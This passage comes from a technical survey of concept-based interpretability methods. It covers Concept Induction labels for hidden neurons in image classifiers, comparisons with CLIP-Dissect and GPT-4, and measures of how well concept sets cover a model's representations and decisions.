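Concept Induction takes a set $P$ of positive examples, a set $N$ of negative examples and an ontology $K$ that describes them all. To label a neuron, researchers put the inputs that activate it strongly into $P$ and those that barely activate it into $N$. A program then searches for a class expression that is true of everything in $P$ and false of everything in $N$.

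Class expressions come from description logic, the family of formal languages behind OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web. The simplest expression is the name of a class, such as "skyscraper". The symbol $\sqcap$ means "and". Hitzler's group assigns each photograph to the classes of the objects it shows, so a photograph belongs to "road $\sqcap$ car" if it shows both a road and a car. Each photograph also belongs to every class above those in the hierarchy.

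The notation $K\models E(x)$ means that the ontology implies that $x$ belongs to the expression $E$. A perfect expression satisfies

$$K\models E(p)\ \text{for all } p\in P,\qquad K\not\models E(n)\ \text{for all } n\in N$$

The second condition requires only that the ontology does not imply that $n$ belongs to $E$, so a street photograph with a crosswalk counts as having none if nobody labeled the crosswalk.

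A perfect expression often doesn't exist, so the program ranks imperfect ones by the induction coverage score, the share of examples that an expression sorts correctly:

$$\mathrm{score}(E)=\frac{|\{p\in P : K\models E(p)\}|+|\{n\in N : K\not\models E(n)\}|}{|P\cup N|}$$

Suppose a neuron has 50 positive and 50 negative examples, and "crosswalk" is true of 45 positives and 10 negatives. The expression classifies 45 positives and 40 negatives correctly, so its score is 85/100, or 0.85.

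As with the workrooms and warehouses earlier, the score is misleading when the two groups differ greatly in size. Averaging the share of positives sorted correctly with the share of negatives sorted correctly would avoid this. "Crosswalk" would still get 0.85 in the balanced example, and an expression true of nothing would always get 0.5.

The search is also difficult because two million classes form about two trillion pairs. DL-Learner, an established system that supports a wide range of expressions, cannot handle an ontology of that size. The group therefore uses ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals), which is faster because it considers a narrower range of expressions and simplifies the reasoning.

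### Labelling the neurons of a scene classifier

The main experiment concerns a network that recognises types of scene. Dalal and colleagues first published it in 2024, and the latest account is the journal version by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained the image network ResNet50V2 on 6,187 photographs from ADE20K to recognise ten types of scene, including kitchens, bedrooms, streets and highways. It reached an accuracy of 86 per cent on validation photographs.
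2. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded the activations of 64 neurons in its final hidden layer.
3. For each neuron, they put photographs that reached at least 80 per cent of its highest activation into $P$, and those at 20 per cent or less into $N$. They left out the rest.
4. They linked the objects marked in each photograph to Wikipedia-derived classes with exactly the same name, ran ECII, and kept the expression with the highest score.
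5. They searched Google Images for each label and collected up to 200 pictures. They ran 80 per cent of these through the network, and considered the label confirmed if at least 80 per cent of those pictures activated the neuron.
6. They used the remaining pictures for a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all pictures by activation and checks whether those for the label rank higher than the others.

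Fourteen neurons never responded to any photograph, which left 50 to label. For neuron 1, ECII returned "crosswalk". Of the 186 crosswalk pictures in the confirmation step, 165 activated the neuron (88.7 per cent), compared with 28.9 per cent of the pictures retrieved for other labels. In the final test, the neuron's average activation was 4.17 for crosswalks and 0.67 for other pictures. Some pictures from searches for "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a main road) and "fire hydrant" also activated the neuron, so it may respond partly to roads in general.

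The table shows the results for five of the 50 neurons, including two whose labels failed. The last two columns give the percentage of pictures that activated the neuron.

| Neuron | Label | Induction coverage score | Pictures for the label | Pictures for other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7 | 28.9 |
| 41 | Open fireplace and coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5 | 16.4 |
| 43 | Central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
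| 28 | Flooring and fluorescent tube | 1.000 | 38.3 | 33.2 |
| 60 | Paper towels and jar | 0.999 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Dalal and colleagues confirmed the labels of 20 neurons. The induction coverage score did not help predict which labels would be confirmed, averaging 0.993 for those 20 and 0.992 for the other 30. The label "paper towels and jar" fit the original photographs almost perfectly, but no new picture of these objects activated the neuron. There were far fewer positive photographs than negative ones, so almost any expression that is rarely true would have scored well. With so many classes to choose from, ECII could also find a pair of objects that appeared together in the few positive photographs by chance.

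The confirmation step is much more informative because it uses new pictures, but its criterion is looser than stated. The notes to the results count a neuron as activated only above 80 per cent of its maximum, yet the percentages match those the same study gives for any activation above zero. Neuron 43 responded at least slightly to 85 per cent of the pictures for other labels, so a response alone is almost no evidence of a central reservation. The strength of the response is more useful. In the final test, the neuron's median activation was 8.08 for central reservations and 3.60 for other pictures.

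Comparison pictures, which are retrieved for other labels, can also show the labelled object. Neuron 0, labelled "building", was the only one of the 20 neurons that failed the statistical test. Its comparison pictures included results of searches for "skyscraper", although every skyscraper is a building. These results cannot explain the whole failure, because they supplied at most 123 of the 671 comparison pictures. Even if all 123 activated the neuron, so did about 67 per cent of the others. Many of those, such as pictures of roads and crosswalks, probably contain buildings too. Using the ontology to exclude pictures retrieved for subclasses of the label could have removed some of these cases automatically.

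### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

Dalal and colleagues also labelled the same neurons with two other methods. The first, CLIP-Dissect, uses the image and text model CLIP to choose one of the 20,000 most common English words for each neuron. For the second, they gave the language model GPT-4 lists of the objects marked in the positive and negative photographs and asked what the positive photographs had that the negative ones lacked. They then put all three sets of labels through the same confirmation and statistical test.

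| Method | Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Distinct confirmed labels | Confirmed neurons that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | About 2 million classes | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | Free choice | 27 | 14 | 25 |

One of GPT-4's two failures is probably a misprint, because the reported test statistic of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, not the printed 0.164.

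Dalal and colleagues judge Concept Induction the best method in this test because it produced the most distinct labels. GPT-4, however, found a confirmed label for more neurons. Its labels repeat because 22 of the 27 name one of the ten scene types, sometimes with a word such as "urban" or "interior" added. Some of its labels are also near-synonyms, such as "kitchen" and "kitchen scene", which are counted as distinct in the total of 14.

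These repetitive labels may still be accurate, because the layer comes just before the network's output, where one would expect neurons to respond to whole scenes. For neuron 1, GPT-4 suggested "street scene", and 92.1 per cent of new pictures for that label activated the neuron, slightly more than for "crosswalk". Deciding between the two would require a set of pictures of streets without crosswalks, which the experiment lacks. If "street scene" is the better label, it still doesn't explain how the network recognised a street, a weakness it shares with the concept "albums" for a text about an album. Concept Induction worked only from marked objects, so it was more likely to name a part of the scene.

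CLIP-Dissect did worst on this neuron. It chose "restaurants", which activated the neuron in only 32 per cent of pictures, and it gave the same label to six other neurons. But it needs no annotations, while the other two methods relied on lists of marked objects.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the researchers could give it only one negative photograph per scene type because of the prompt's length. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a current language model would do with all the examples.

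### Error margins

A neuron's label describes what activates it, but a user who sees the neuron activate wants to know whether the concept is present. Dalal and colleagues address this with error margins. A concept's error margin is the percentage of images without the concept that activate its neuron above a chosen threshold. They calculated it for thresholds of zero and of 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the neuron's maximum activation.

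For neuron 62 and the label "buffet", the margins on pictures from Google were 32.7, 12.4, 3.7 and 0.8 per cent. Dalal and colleagues interpret the second figure to mean that when the neuron exceeds 20 per cent of its maximum, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4 per cent of cases. This confuses two different percentages. The margin is a share of the images without a buffet, while a user needs the share of detections that are wrong. If $m$ is the margin, $r$ is the share of images with the concept that pass the threshold, and $\pi$ is the share of all images that contain the concept, then

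$$\text{share of detections that are wrong}=\frac{m(1-\pi)}{m(1-\pi)+r\pi}$$

If 20 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and the neuron detects all 20, about 121 of its 141 detections (86 per cent) are still wrong, because it also passes the threshold for 12.4 per cent of the other 980. A false-positive rate this high is therefore reassuring only when the concept is common.

Combining neurons reduces the margins. Four neurons had labels that included "skyscraper". Neuron 22 alone was active for 54.9 per cent of pictures for other labels, but all four were active together for only 13.1 per cent. With a threshold of 20 per cent of the maximum, the margin was 21.9 per cent for neuron 22 and 0.9 per cent for the group. However, the group was active for only 80.6 per cent of skyscraper pictures, compared with 99.4 per cent for neuron 22 alone. Those figures are for any activation above zero, and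 the study doesn't report how many skyscrapers the group detected at the higher thresholds.

A layer of 64 neurons has $2^{64}$ possible groups, far too many to test. Dalal and colleagues therefore tried only combinations of neurons whose labels were related in meaning.

They then checked the margins on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K. The existing annotations were too incomplete, so they paid people to mark which of the concepts each photograph showed. For activations above 20 per cent of the maximum, the margin was no higher on these photographs than on the Google pictures for 28 of 33 concepts. "Buffet" was an exception, with 25.8 per cent on ADE20K and 12.4 on Google. At the 60 per cent threshold, the margin was no higher for only 15 of the 33. The differences were mostly small in absolute terms, but a user who chose the strictest threshold would still get more false detections than expected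 for more than half the concepts.

Some margins fell sharply. For "building", measured with two neurons together, the share active above zero dropped from 43.4 to 11.5 per cent, and for "road" it dropped from 44.6 to 8.5 per cent. This fits the suspicion that many of the Google pictures retrieved for other labels contained buildings and roads, though the two collections also differ in style and subject.

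### A second scene dataset

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network, InceptionV3, and with SUN2012, another collection of scene photographs with marked objects. The network reached a validation accuracy of 92.7 per cent. They again labelled 64 neurons and required that at least 80 per cent of a label's new pictures activate its neuron. They collected up to 100 pictures per label. For a label with the full 100, they used 80 in this step, so at least 64 had to activate the neuron.

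Thirty-two neurons met the criterion, and 29 of those also passed the statistical test. The labels that failed it were "plant" and one instance each of "cars" and "field". The 32 neurons have 24 distinct labels, compared with 20 confirmed neurons and 19 distinct labels in the earlier study, which used ADE20K. Sen Sarma and colleagues instead compare their neuron count, 32, with the earlier study's label count, 19.

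Some of these confirmations are fragile because the cutoff is fixed. Four neurons only just met it, at exactly 80 per cent. On the 20 pictures per label held back for the statistical test, five of the 32 fell below the cutoff, and the lowest was "bedroom and duvet" at 65 per cent. With so few pictures, some would fall below it by chance.

The result shows that the method works with another network and another set of annotations. It is weaker evidence that the method works for other subject matter, because nine of the ten scene types were the same as in the ADE20K experiment. The tenth was snowy mountains, and six of the 32 confirmed neurons got the label "snowy mountain", which restates the class.

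The criterion does little to establish how broad a label should be. ECII's label "broccoli and cheese" was confirmed for one neuron, with 94 per cent of the new pictures activating it. A neuron that responds to any plate of food would probably give the same result. Pictures of fruit or bread could show whether this neuron responds to food more generally, and an ontology would be a good source of such neighbouring concepts.

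### Annotated inputs and image measurements

Concept Induction can describe inputs only in terms of annotations that a person or program has already attached to them. In the two scene studies, the annotations were names of marked objects, so a class could apply to a photograph only if it was the class of a marked object or lay above such a class in the hierarchy. Most of the two million classes therefore could not become labels. The 20 confirmed labels for ADE20K all name concrete things that an annotator could have marked, such as night tables and taps. None is a broader class such as "furniture" or "vehicle", so the hierarchy seems to have added little to the annotators' vocabulary in this experiment.

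*Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data* (Das, Dalal and Hitzler) extends the analysis of single neurons to text, which also requires labelled inputs.

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* replaces object classes with measurements that software can calculate from any image. It examines what neurons respond to in the background of photographs, using networks that identify crops, weeds and plant diseases. The inputs are patches of 20 by 20 pixels from the corners and centre of each photograph. Most of these patches show little or none of the plant, but on one dataset of crops and weeds, networks had classified such patches correctly 86 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

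The software describes each patch with 338 numbers for properties such as edges, texture and brightness. The researchers divided the range of each number into intervals and made every interval a class in a small ontology. For example, one measurement of texture uses Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. A patch with a value of 0.1225 on one of these filters belongs to the interval from 0.105 to 0.150. DL-Learner, which can handle an ontology this small, then looks for expressions such as

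$$\text{Image}\sqcap\exists\,\text{hasGabor2}.[0.105,\,0.150]$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "has at least one", so this expression covers images with a value for that Gabor filter in the given interval.

The study used 70 per cent of the patches to find expressions and the other 30 per cent to test them. A neuron-feature pair (a neuron and one family of measurements) had to pass two tests. First, patches that fit the expression had to activate the neuron significantly more than patches that didn't. Second, the difference had to be at least medium-sized. If there are no ties, this means the fitting patch has the higher activation in about two-thirds or more of all comparisons between a patch that fits and one that doesn't.

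Of 105,000 possible pairs, 48,013 produced a testable expression, and 13,164 of these (27.4 per cent) passed. The other pairs could not be tested, because DL-Learner found nothing useful or too few patches fell on one side. For one family of measurements, every run that gave a result returned only "Thing", the class that contains everything. Chance could produce about 2,400 significant results in 48,013 tests, and fewer given the size requirement, so most of the pairs that passed are probably real associations.

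The average validation rate was 40.2 per cent at middle layers, 26.9 per cent at somewhat deeper layers and 12.0 per cent at deep ones. The study takes this as a sign that networks encode the visual character of the background mainly at middle layers. That is plausible, but the measurements favour this result because they describe edges and textures, which earlier layers tend to represent. A deep neuron that responds to leaves as such would match none of them well.

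The choice of measurements may also contribute to the difference between depths. The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet, decide which families to test at which layers. Edge and Gabor measurements had the highest validation rates (64.5 and 60.9 per cent), but each had fewer than half as many tested pairs as Tamura, another texture family, so they were probably tested at fewer layers. If those layers were mainly middle ones, part of the difference between depths is due to differences between families.

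A high validation rate did not mean that a network relied heavily on the background. The rate was 29 per cent for the crop and weed dataset, where networks did well on patches alone, and 28 per cent for a flower dataset, where they did barely better than chance. A neuron can respond to soil texture without that response affecting the network's answer.

Defining concepts by measurements removes the need for annotators but makes the concepts harder to understand. Few people could picture a Gabor value between 0.105 and 0.150 the way they can picture a crosswalk. The ontology in this study groups the intervals by measurement but contains no knowledge of agriculture, so a person still has to work out that a certain texture means gravel or dry soil.

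### Reading concepts from the whole layer

Assigning one label per neuron works badly when the layer spreads a concept over several neurons, as it did with "skyscraper". A single label also leaves out a neuron's other roles. For example, ECII's third suggestion for the crosswalk neuron was "bushes, bush", and 48 per cent of the pictures for that label activated the neuron. Thirty of the 50 active neurons in the ADE20K network got no confirmed label, but they may still carry information in combination with others.

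A classifier that uses all the activations together can find such combinations. As *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs* notes, researchers have trained classifiers to map a network's activations to ontology concepts and then used those concepts to explain the network's outputs. For example, one classifier might detect "shower stall" and another "cistern". If the ontology lists both as bathroom fixtures, a program can cite them as reasons for the output "bathroom". This method leaves the network unchanged, but someone has to choose the concepts first and supply labelled examples of each.

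If $a$ is the vector of activations, a linear classifier for concept $c$ reports that the concept is present when

$$w_c\cdot a+b_c>0$$

where training sets the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$. The weights define a direction in the representation space, just as in TCAV. A single-neuron label is the special case in which all the weights except one are zero.

Dalal and colleagues used such classifiers to check the concepts from all three labelling methods, including those they had not confirmed for any single neuron. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier and a more flexible nonlinear one on the 64 activations, using pictures from Google as examples.

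| Source of concepts | Number of concepts | Average accuracy, linear | Average accuracy, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 69 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 91.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 87.6 | 88.9 |

Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect had nearly the same accuracy, but Concept Induction supplied three times as many concepts. Dalal and colleagues point out that, with linear classifiers, the average for Concept Induction rises to 96.0 per cent if one keeps only its 22 most accurate concepts, to match the number from CLIP-Dissect. This is weaker evidence for Concept Induction because it compares the best third of one list with the whole of the other.

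Accuracy fell below 80 per cent for only one of the 69 concepts, although most of the 50 neurons had no confirmed label. The layer as a whole therefore distinguishes many concepts that no single neuron represents reliably.

If each concept has a direction, one can also check whether the directions agree with the links in the ontology. If "skyscraper" is a subclass of "building", every vector classified as a skyscraper should also be classified as a building. With linear classifiers, this can hold for all possible vectors only if the two directions are identical. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the skyscraper classifier requires $a_1>1$, and the building classifier requires $a_1+a_2>1$. The vector (2, −3) is then classified as a skyscraper but not as a building. This conflict cannot occur if the second neuron's activation is never negative, as is common.

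Such a check should therefore use vectors that the model produces. One can run a set of images through the network and count those that the classifiers accept as skyscrapers but reject as buildings. A high count would suggest that the classifiers have learned something other than what their names mean. For example, the "building" classifier might detect low houses seen from the street. The ontology can also cause such mismatches. Wikipedia's hierarchy lists "building" under "engineering", but a classifier for engineering may well reject pictures of ordinary houses even if the network represents houses well.

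## Measuring what the concept set leaves out

In the Yelp experiment with Concept Layers, the concept scores preserved sentiment although no concept on the list described it. Whether the list has good coverage depends on what it is supposed to cover. Coverage of the subject matter is the share of relevant ideas that appear on the list, and the Yelp list has none for sentiment. Coverage of the variance is the share of the differences between the model's vectors that the concept scores preserve. Coverage of the decisions is how much of the model's output one can recover from the scores, and the Yelp list does well on this measure.

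### Ideas missing from the list

Measuring coverage of the subject matter requires a separate list of ideas that the set ought to contain. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* uses a benchmark of target concepts. If $B$ is the set of targets and $V$ the concept set, the coverage is

$$\mathrm{cov}(V)=\frac{|B\cap V|}{|B|}$$

The share of targets that appear in a fixed concept list limits how often any method that picks concepts from that list can succeed. If the list contains 60 per cent of the targets, and the method ranks a listed target among its top five 70 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of cases. Better ranking can raise that to 60 per cent at most.

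A search improves coverage only if it finds more of the targets than a random selection of the same size would. On average, 12,800 concepts chosen at random from the paper's inventory of 87,157 would contain 14.7 per cent of the targets in the inventory, and 38,400 would contain 44 per cent.

Even a long concept list can miss details that a task needs. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tested a general list of 15,000 concepts on datasets its model had not trained on. The model classified everyday objects (CIFAR-10) with 95.3 per cent accuracy, close to the 96.2 per cent of CLIP without a bottleneck. Its accuracy on bird species was 36.3 per cent, against 62.3 per cent for CLIP. The paper suggests that the list may lack some attributes that distinguish similar birds.

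### Variance that the scores lose

To measure coverage of the variance, one rebuilds each vector from its concept scores and checks how far the result is from the original. The pseudo-inverse in the Concept Layer already does the rebuilding, and *Concepts from Representations* likewise defines reconstruction error as the distance between the original image vectors and the closest combinations of concept vectors. Dividing the squared error by the total variance makes it comparable between models. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) writes as

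$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\sum_i\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|x_i-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $x_i$ is an original vector, $\hat{x}_i$ its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average of the originals. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the reconstruction is no better than using the average vector for every input.

In the earlier restaurant example, "food" and "service" could express the first two numbers of a review's vector but not the third. Suppose that over many reviews the three numbers have variances of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. The concepts miss only the third number's variance, so the FVU is 0.01/0.08, or 12.5 per cent. This calculation assumes that the average vector is subtracted first. If the third number averages 0.4 and that step is skipped, the mean squared error rises to 0.01 + 0.4² = 0.17. Dividing by the same total variance of 0.08 gives an FVU of 2.1, although the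 concepts are the same.

Once the mean is subtracted from the representations, no set of 100 concepts can explain more variance than the first 100 principal components. Comparing 100 selected concepts with those components and with 100 random concepts shows how much the selection achieved.

A low FVU can still hide a large gap. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies language models in which one direction accounts for most of the variance. If $w_1$ is that direction's share, the total splits into

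$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{1}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where $\mathrm{FVU}_1$ is the fraction unexplained along the dominant direction and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ the fraction unexplained in all the others. For the model Qwen-2.5-7B, sparse autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33.0 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. The same could happen with a concept set, so it is worth reporting the FVU with and without the largest principal component.

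Variance also says little about which differences the model uses. *VASAE* (2026) therefore reports a second measure, for which it puts the reconstruction back into a language model and checks how well the model still predicts the next token. If $L$ is the prediction loss, the recovered share is

$$\frac{L(\text{zero vector})-L(\text{reconstruction})}{L(\text{zero vector})-L(\text{original})}$$

This measure can overstate the quality of the reconstruction, because a model that receives only zeros usually predicts very badly. If the loss is 3.0 with the original vectors, 3.4 with the reconstruction and 11.0 with zeros, the recovered share is 95 per cent, even though a rise from 3.0 to 3.4 is a serious loss of quality.

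### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure for classifiers. They split the model $f$ into the layers that produce the representation and the later layers $h$. They compute the concept scores $v_c(x)$ for an input $x$, train a small network $g$ to turn those scores back into a representation, and pass the result to $h$, which stays unchanged. The completeness score is

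$$\eta_f(c_1,\dots,c_m)=\frac{\sup_g P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'}h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big]-a_r}{P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'}f_{y'}(x)\big]-a_r}$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $\sup_g$ means that one uses the best $g$ available. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they allow the same accuracy as the original model.

On film reviews, Yeh and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 0.9, and four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so the accuracy from the concepts alone must have been about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.89. The concepts were directions that an algorithm had learned by maximising completeness, not concepts from an ontology, and people could interpret them only through typical phrases, such as those containing "worst" and "awful". The result still shows how few directions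 a two-class task can need.

Completeness can jump suddenly as one adds concepts. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes when an odd number of $m$ independent yes-or-no concepts are present. Someone who knows all but one of them can only guess the answer, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept joins the set, when it rises to 1. A search that adds one concept at a time and looks for an immediate gain would find none before then.

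*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out that training $g$ makes the score slow to compute. It shows that no training is needed for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, because the best strategy is to guess the model's more common answer for each value of the concept. Suppose 40 per cent of reviews mention rude staff, and the model calls 90 per cent of those bad and 70 per cent of the others good. Guessing "bad" for reviews that mention rude staff and "good" for the rest matches the model in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 78 per cent of cases.

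That calculation compares the guesses with the model's answers, while Yeh and colleagues' formula compares them with the correct labels. Under their formula, a concept set could therefore reach a completeness of 1 even if its guesses contain quite different mistakes from the model's answers.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Two classifiers with 80 per cent accuracy can agree on only 60 per cent of texts if they never make a mistake on the same one. To explain the original model, the concept scores need to reproduce its mistakes too, and equal accuracy does not show that they do.

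Simhi and Markovitch therefore measured agreement directly. In the sentence-triplet test described earlier, the encoder and the concept scores agreed on 82.0 per cent of triplets, although the encoder was correct on only 72.6 per cent and the concept scores on 69.2 per cent. Since each triplet has only two possible answers, it follows that both were wrong on 20.1 per cent. The concept scores repeated about 73 per cent of the encoder's mistakes, whereas they would have repeated about 31 per cent if the two had made mistakes independently.

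Raw agreement has a weakness of its own, because two classifiers that both choose the same class most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_k p_k q_k$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of cases that the two classifiers assign to class $k$. Kappa is 1 when the classifiers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

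For example, two classifiers label the same 100 reviews "good" or "bad". Both label 85 "good" and 5 "bad". They disagree on the other 10, and each labels 5 of those "good", so each labels 90 reviews "good" in total. The observed agreement is 0.90, the chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If both had instead labeled 45 reviews "good" and 45 "bad", with the other 10 split as before, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80.

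### Agreement on seven text datasets

Simhi and Markovitch's main test is the comparison of classifiers mentioned earlier. It uses 768 concepts, which selective refinement chose using the training texts as its corpus. They ran the comparison with random forests (100 decision trees, each at most five questions deep) and with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a text according to the five most similar training texts. "Points lost" is the accuracy with the original vectors minus the accuracy with the concept scores.

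| Dataset | Forest: agreement | Forest: kappa | Forest: points lost | Neighbours: agreement | Neighbours: kappa | Neighbours: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.61 | 0.58 | 11.6 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8.0 |
| Yahoo | 0.63 | 0.59 | 3.6 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 4.0 |
| Ohsumed | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 7.2 |
| DBpedia | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.92 | −0.1 |
| AG News | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
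| R8 | 0.87 | 0.76 | −0.1 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 4.2 |
| BBC News | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.6 |

Comparing accuracy alone can hide disagreement between models. On Ohsumed, a collection of medical abstracts, the two forests differed by only 1.1 points in accuracy (40.4 and 41.5 per cent) but gave different answers for 31 per cent of the texts. Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. On R8, a set of news stories, the forests have the same raw agreement as on AG News, but kappa is lower because chance agreement is higher, at roughly 45 per cent compared with 25.

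These figures can reflect more than missing information. As explained earlier, the scores for 768 linearly independent concept vectors keep all the information in the original vectors. The classifiers can still disagree, because each split in a decision tree uses one number, and the concept scores arrange the same information differently. Two forests trained on the original vectors would also disagree sometimes, since their training involves chance. Without knowing how often, we can't tell how much of the 39 per cent disagreement on 20 Newsgroups comes from the concepts.

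The nearest-neighbour classifier uses all the numbers at once and agrees more often on every dataset. On Ohsumed, its accuracy fell from 72.4 to 65.2 per cent with the concept scores. The forests did not show this loss because they were already so inaccurate that the concept scores hardly made them worse.

The choice of tasks favours the concept set. Simhi and Markovitch left out sentiment tasks for lack of suitable concepts, so the table covers only subjects for which they expected the set to work. Including sentiment would have tested coverage better, although leakage could have made the result look too good, as on Yelp. High agreement also doesn't show that the concept names fit.

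Keeping or removing the parents of expanded concepts made little difference. Without them, the forests' agreement stayed the same on two datasets and rose by one or two percentage points on the other five.

### How many concepts are enough

Simhi and Markovitch say that much smaller sets worked almost as well as 768 concepts, but give no figures. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests this in more detail. It ranks concepts by how strongly the model associates them with the class names, keeps the top ones and retrains the bottleneck on them. It then retrains on random subsets of the same size for comparison. With the full list of 370 concepts for birds, accuracy is 76.46 per cent.

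| Concepts | Accuracy, ranked | Accuracy, random | Images with at least one concept, ranked | Images with at least one concept, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.62 | 10.92 | 44.80 | 22.59 |
| 100 | 48.08 | 24.25 | 58.91 | 46.56 |
| 200 | 60.16 | 65.54 | 82.90 | 85.41 |
| 300 | 70.74 | 72.44 | 88.64 | 94.15 |

The ranked subset beat the random one by 27.70 points with 50 concepts and by 23.83 with 100, but the random subset was ahead with 200. The paper links this to the last two columns, which show that the random subsets also applied to more images at the larger sizes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the top 50 concepts and the random 100 applied to similar shares of the images (45 and 47 per cent), yet the top 50 gave an accuracy 14 points higher. The choice of concepts therefore also matters at small sizes. The ranking scores each concept separately, so it may add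 near-duplicates as the list grows, which would help the random subsets catch up.

On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 4,751 concepts, the advantage of ranking was much smaller, at 4.64 points with 500 concepts and 2.94 with 1,000. Accuracy was 80.38 per cent with 2,000 ranked concepts, and adding the other 2,751 raised it by only 1.4 points.

Other results from 2026 suggest that the right number of concepts depends on the task and the classifier. Stammer and colleagues needed at most 27 concepts to reach 90 per cent of their model's full accuracy on three image datasets, and only a few more to reach 98 per cent. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) varied the number of concepts in several kinds of bottleneck model. Models that combined concepts more flexibly improved as the list grew, but models that used logical rules got worse because they are less robust to a mistake in a single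 concept.

A list with near-duplicates is also less varied than its length suggests. Yeh and colleagues learned 70 concepts for animal photographs, then removed one of any two whose vectors had a dot product above 0.95, which left 53. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) checks the whole list at once with singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a matrix and gives each a size. For two concept vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99, the sizes are 1.41 and 0.10, so the pair counts for little more than one concept. This method could shrink the paper's list considerably with little loss of performance.

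### Searching for a sufficient set

Instead of choosing a size in advance, one can choose how much performance to keep and look for the smallest set that keeps it. Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCBM*, do this with a bottleneck model that has learned which concepts tend to occur together, imply each other or exclude each other. It can use these relations to fill in concepts whose values are missing. The search has four steps:

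1. Rank the concepts by multiplying two numbers: how strongly the correct answer's score reacts to the concept, and how much the model relies on its direct prediction of the concept instead of inferring it from others.
2. For a candidate set $S$, keep the model's predictions for the concepts in $S$ and mark all others as unknown, with a probability of 0.5. Let the model fill in the unknown ones and predict the answer.
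3. Calculate how much performance remains, compared with the full set:

$$R_{\text{concept}}(S)=\frac{\mathrm{F1}(S)}{\mathrm{F1}(\text{full})},\qquad R_{\text{task}}(S)=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(S)}{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{full})}$$

4. Find the shortest section from the top of the ranking for which both ratios reach the target. Then try removing its concepts one by one, starting with the lowest-ranked, and drop each one that the set can do without.

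This usually gives a compact set, but not necessarily the smallest, because 112 concepts have too many subsets to test every one.

| Dataset | Concepts for 90% | Concepts for 95% | Concepts for 98% | Concepts for 100% | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells | 16 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Birds | 64 | 88 | 94 | 99 | 112 |
| Synthetic access-control events | 8 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 |

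These sets are large compared with the 27 concepts of Stammer and colleagues, partly because Sui and colleagues also require the model to recover the concepts that are not in the set. This requirement is stricter than necessary for someone who needs only the right answer.

They also searched for a separate set for each class and found one for 166 of the 200 bird species, with 8.42 concepts on average. For the California gull, a white forehead was enough. This search used only pictures of the species being explained, so it could not penalise a set that also fits other white-headed birds. The later test included other species, and balanced accuracy averaged 97.38 per cent. However, high balanced accuracy can be misleading when a class is rare, as with the error margins for single neurons. A set that recognises every California gull and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of other birds would score 97.5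 per cent, but if all 200 species were equally common, only about one in eleven of its detections would be correct.

Finding a sufficient set shows which concepts the full list could do without, but not what the full list lacks, because sufficiency is measured against that list.

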